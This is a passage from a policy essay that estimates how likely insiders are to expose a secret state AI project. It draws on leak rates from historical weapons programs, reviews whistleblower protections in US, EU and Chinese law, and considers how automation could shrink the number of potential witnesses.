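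The estimate also depends on what counts as a report. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was one of the most tightly guarded programs in American history, but it led to more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). The project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak. If it had kept that many for three years, there would have been roughly one investigation for every 260 person-years, and at that rate an AI project of 300 people would have about a 90% chance of at least one leak within two years. But these cases covered any unauthorised disclosure of classified information, including careless remarks that would rarely tell another government that a treaty had been broken.

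After all these corrections, a reasonable range for the chance that someone among 300 people reports within two years seems to be under 1% to about 20%, with the Soviet pathogen experts' 2% to 4% somewhere in the middle. The range does not account for whether anyone would believe the report or act on it.

### How many people a secret AI project needs

The number of insiders matters as much as their willingness to report. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that developers named in their papers on three models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4 (85 of them core contributors), 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. At Dimona's rate, a two-year project with GPT-4's 287 contributors would have a 17% chance of producing a report, and one with Gemini's 1,254 would have a 57% chance. At the rates for Soviet pathogen experts, the larger project's chance would be only 8% to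 15%.

The three numbers are not strictly comparable because the developers defined a contributor differently. The counts also probably leave out many people who could notice a secret project, such as data center builders, maintenance staff and suppliers' employees. OpenAI's list excludes Microsoft, which helped provide the computing infrastructure. But a company that publishes its model has no reason to hide the work from its own staff, whereas a state would try to keep the number of people who understood the project well below the number who worked on it.

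Scher starts instead from the number of researchers in the world relevant to the most advanced AI, and considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate. If an agreement made the research a crime, he would expect the total effort to fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative. For every 10,000 researchers today, that would leave the work of 100 to 1,000 people, spread over all the secret projects in the world. On that estimate, a single project of 300 people would be large.

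Automation could shrink the number of people able to expose a state AI program much further. AI systems now write code and run experiments that used to need engineers, and no person has to see the tasks they take over. Anthropic (September 2026), in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, estimated that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI (September 2026), in *Research acceleration*, announced that it had built an automated research intern that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct its work and choose the research priorities.

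Neither figure translates directly into job losses. A laboratory that automates a quarter of its research may keep all its staff and do more. If a secret project cut its staff by the same 26%, 300 people would become 222, and the Dimona estimate would fall from 18% to 14%. It would be more worrying if the trend continued and 30 people could do what 300 do now. Over two years they would accumulate only 60 person-years, and the chance of a report would be 2% at Dimona's rate, 0.2% to 0.4% at the pathogen experts' rates and about 0.01% at the rate for all Biopreparat staff. At Dimona's rate, reaching even odds of a report would take about seven years with 300 people and 69 years with 30.

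A project might also start large and shrink. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016), which fixes an error in Grimes's original equations, gives a version of the formula that adds up the risk over time for a group whose size changes. If staff fell steadily from 300 to 30 over two years, they would accumulate 330 person-years, and the chance of a report at Dimona's rate would be about 10%. The formula excludes people from the day they leave, although they still know what they saw. This omission matters because Vanunu spoke only after he had lost his job.

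Some people would be hard to replace with AI. Baker and colleagues expect humans to remain as leaders, as data center builders and maintenance staff, and as overseers of the AI systems. They also suggest that developers might have to train automated engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A state could remove this behaviour, but it would need people to do so, and they would become witnesses. Scher adds that inspectors could monitor AI systems far more intrusively than they could monitor people, without raising the same legal objections. However, the systems are very easy to copy, and small models can run on ordinary consumer hardware, where inspectors would struggle to find them. Neither measure would help much with a project hidden from the start until someone had revealed it.

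### What American and European law protects

The laws that protect AI employees mostly concern companies. California's general whistleblower statute covers reports of lawbreaking. In 2025 the state added SB 53, which protects reports that a large AI company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* (2026), SB 53 covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of specified safety incidents. That could include a safety researcher but probably not an engineer who only keeps the chips running.

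California's SB 53 doesn't usefully cover classified government work. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity, and a state cannot authorise anyone to disclose what the federal government has classified. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) explains that an employee fired by a company for raising concerns could still sue under California or New York employment law. But winning a retaliation suit would not be a defence to a charge of revealing secrets.

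A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further than California's general statute. According to *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), it would protect reports of substantial and specific dangers to public safety, public health or national security even when the company had broken no law. It would protect these reports only if they went to appropriate government officials or people inside the company, not to the press or watchdog groups. It would also make contracts that waive this protection unenforceable. In January 2026 Cleary Gottlieb still described the bill as a proposal.

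People with security clearances have separate channels. A 1998 law, for example, lets employees and contractors of the intelligence agencies take urgent concerns to the congressional intelligence committees through an inspector general. This channel could matter if a president hid an AI project from Congress as well as from foreign governments. It would not help if the committees knew of the project and approved, because the report would stay inside the government that was breaking the agreement.

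No American law protects someone who takes classified information to a foreign government or an international inspectorate. The Espionage Act punishes people who give defence information to anyone not entitled to receive it, with no exception for disclosures in the public interest. People who disclose trade secrets have slightly more protection. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that federal law gives them immunity if they disclose the secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. The official must be federal, state or local, so disclosure to an inspector from an international body would not qualify.

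An American engineer who reported a secret American project to such a body today would therefore be in much the same legal position as Vanunu. A treaty could change that only if Congress wrote the protection into US law, which is why the draft treaty's ban on criminal charges matters so much.

The European Union has something closer to an international channel. Since November 2025 people have been able to report suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act anonymously to the AI Office in Brussels, bypassing their national authorities. From 2 August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive also forbids retaliation against people who report such breaches. But neither law would cover a French or German engineer on a secret defence project, because the AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the directive leaves national rules on classified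 information in place.

Governments find it easier to protect other countries' insiders than their own. Two bills in Congress would pay people who report illegal exports of AI chips, and Cleary Gottlieb notes that foreigners would be eligible. Under either bill, a Chinese employee who reported a hidden data center running on smuggled chips could earn an American reward. Beri and Baker also suggest giving foreign AI whistleblowers S visas, which the United States reserves for useful informants. But such offers can change with the government. The Securities and Exchange Commission's rewards program is the usual model for these ideas, and according to Debevoise it paid whistleblowers $60 million in the 2025 financial year, far less than in earlier years.

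### China's secrecy law and travel limits

China's rules are stricter. The revised Law on Guarding State Secrets, in force since May 2024, requires people in secret posts to get approval before they go abroad. After they leave the post, the state can restrict their travel and choice of job for a further period. The revision also requires officials to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do harm if leaked. Under the criminal law, passing state secrets to an organisation outside the country can bring life imprisonment or, in the gravest cases, death. An international inspectorate would be such an organisation unless China changed the law to exempt it.

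Travel limits seem to extend to people outside formally secret posts. In February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly out of concern that they might reveal confidential information. The following month The Information reported that some employees of the AI company DeepSeek could not travel freely abroad and that its parent company was holding passports. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, and neither shows how many people the limits affect.

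Even a partial travel ban would close the route that Chang and Pasechnik used. It would also make it harder for a foreign government to meet a researcher before asking anything of them, as the CIA did with Chang. The secured building near the company's offices would avoid both problems by letting the researcher talk without leaving China. But the researcher would still be subject to criminal law, and a state that holds passports can also detain a researcher after the visit.

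### Would AI researchers be readier to talk?

Rotblat thought governments would accept a system that caught 90% to 95% of violations of most arms agreements. Some features of AI work might produce a higher reporting rate than the weapons programs did. But for whistleblowers alone to catch 90% of violations with 300 people over two years, r would have to be about 1 in 260, nearly 12 times Dimona's rate. With 30 people, it would have to be 1 in 26.

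The strongest reason to expect more reports is that many AI experts believe the technology could kill them. A Soviet scientist who made anthrax could expect any attack with it to hit another country. An AI researcher who thinks a secret project might lose control of a very capable system has a selfish reason to stop it as well as a moral one. Some AI workers have already accepted risks to their careers. In 2024 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about serious dangers, soon after news broke that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign broad non-disclosure terms or lose their vested shares. Beri and Baker found apparent moral motives in at least 87% of their cases, even though most of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation.

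But the employees who signed that letter worked for private companies in democracies, and the leaders of a secret state project would presumably avoid hiring anyone who had signed it. They could also persuade those they hired that the danger was greater if a rival got there first. The Soviet biological weapons program used a similar argument. Zilinskas reports that all the former weapons scientists he and a colleague interviewed had been required to attend KGB briefings, where they were told that the United States was developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some found the briefings crude. The claim was false, because the United States had ended its program, but people inside a closed institute had no easy way to check. In an AI race the equivalent claim might be true, or at least hard to disprove, and a researcher who believed it could think that a report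 would help the rival.

Experience abroad probably makes a report somewhat more likely. Many AI researchers have studied or worked in another country, speak English and know foreign colleagues they could contact. They may also find it easier to imagine living elsewhere, which would make an offer of asylum more attractive. But investigators look for foreign ties. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* predicts that an American state project would need even more intensive screening than the Manhattan Project, where the FBI checked every employee for links to rival governments. A careful state could exclude the people with the most foreign contacts, although it might lose some of its best researchers.

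Vanunu had to smuggle in a camera, whereas an AI engineer's evidence, such as training code or records of which chips ran which job, is already digital and takes moments to copy. But copying leaves traces. Scher notes that software that logs users' activity and blocks data from leaving is already widespread in companies and in classified government work. A secret project would surely use it, perhaps with AI systems reading the logs. Text files are also easier to fake than photographs backed by weeks of questioning, so inspectors would want to match them against something physical. An engineer might be safer memorizing an address and a chip count than smuggling out code.

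Insiders who report may often do so early enough to matter in a two-year project. At least 67% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. But half of them went first to someone inside their own organisation. In a state program, that could end the attempt, because the security service would know whom to watch before any inspector received a report.

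A state may watch people outside the research team least closely. Baker and colleagues point out that ordinary anonymous internet channels may still work for employees who are not under close surveillance. A contractor who fitted the cooling system or delivered the electrical transformers would know much less than a researcher, but there might be no security officer reading his messages. Such contractors are not listed among a model's contributors, and automation is unlikely to replace them as quickly as it replaces programmers.
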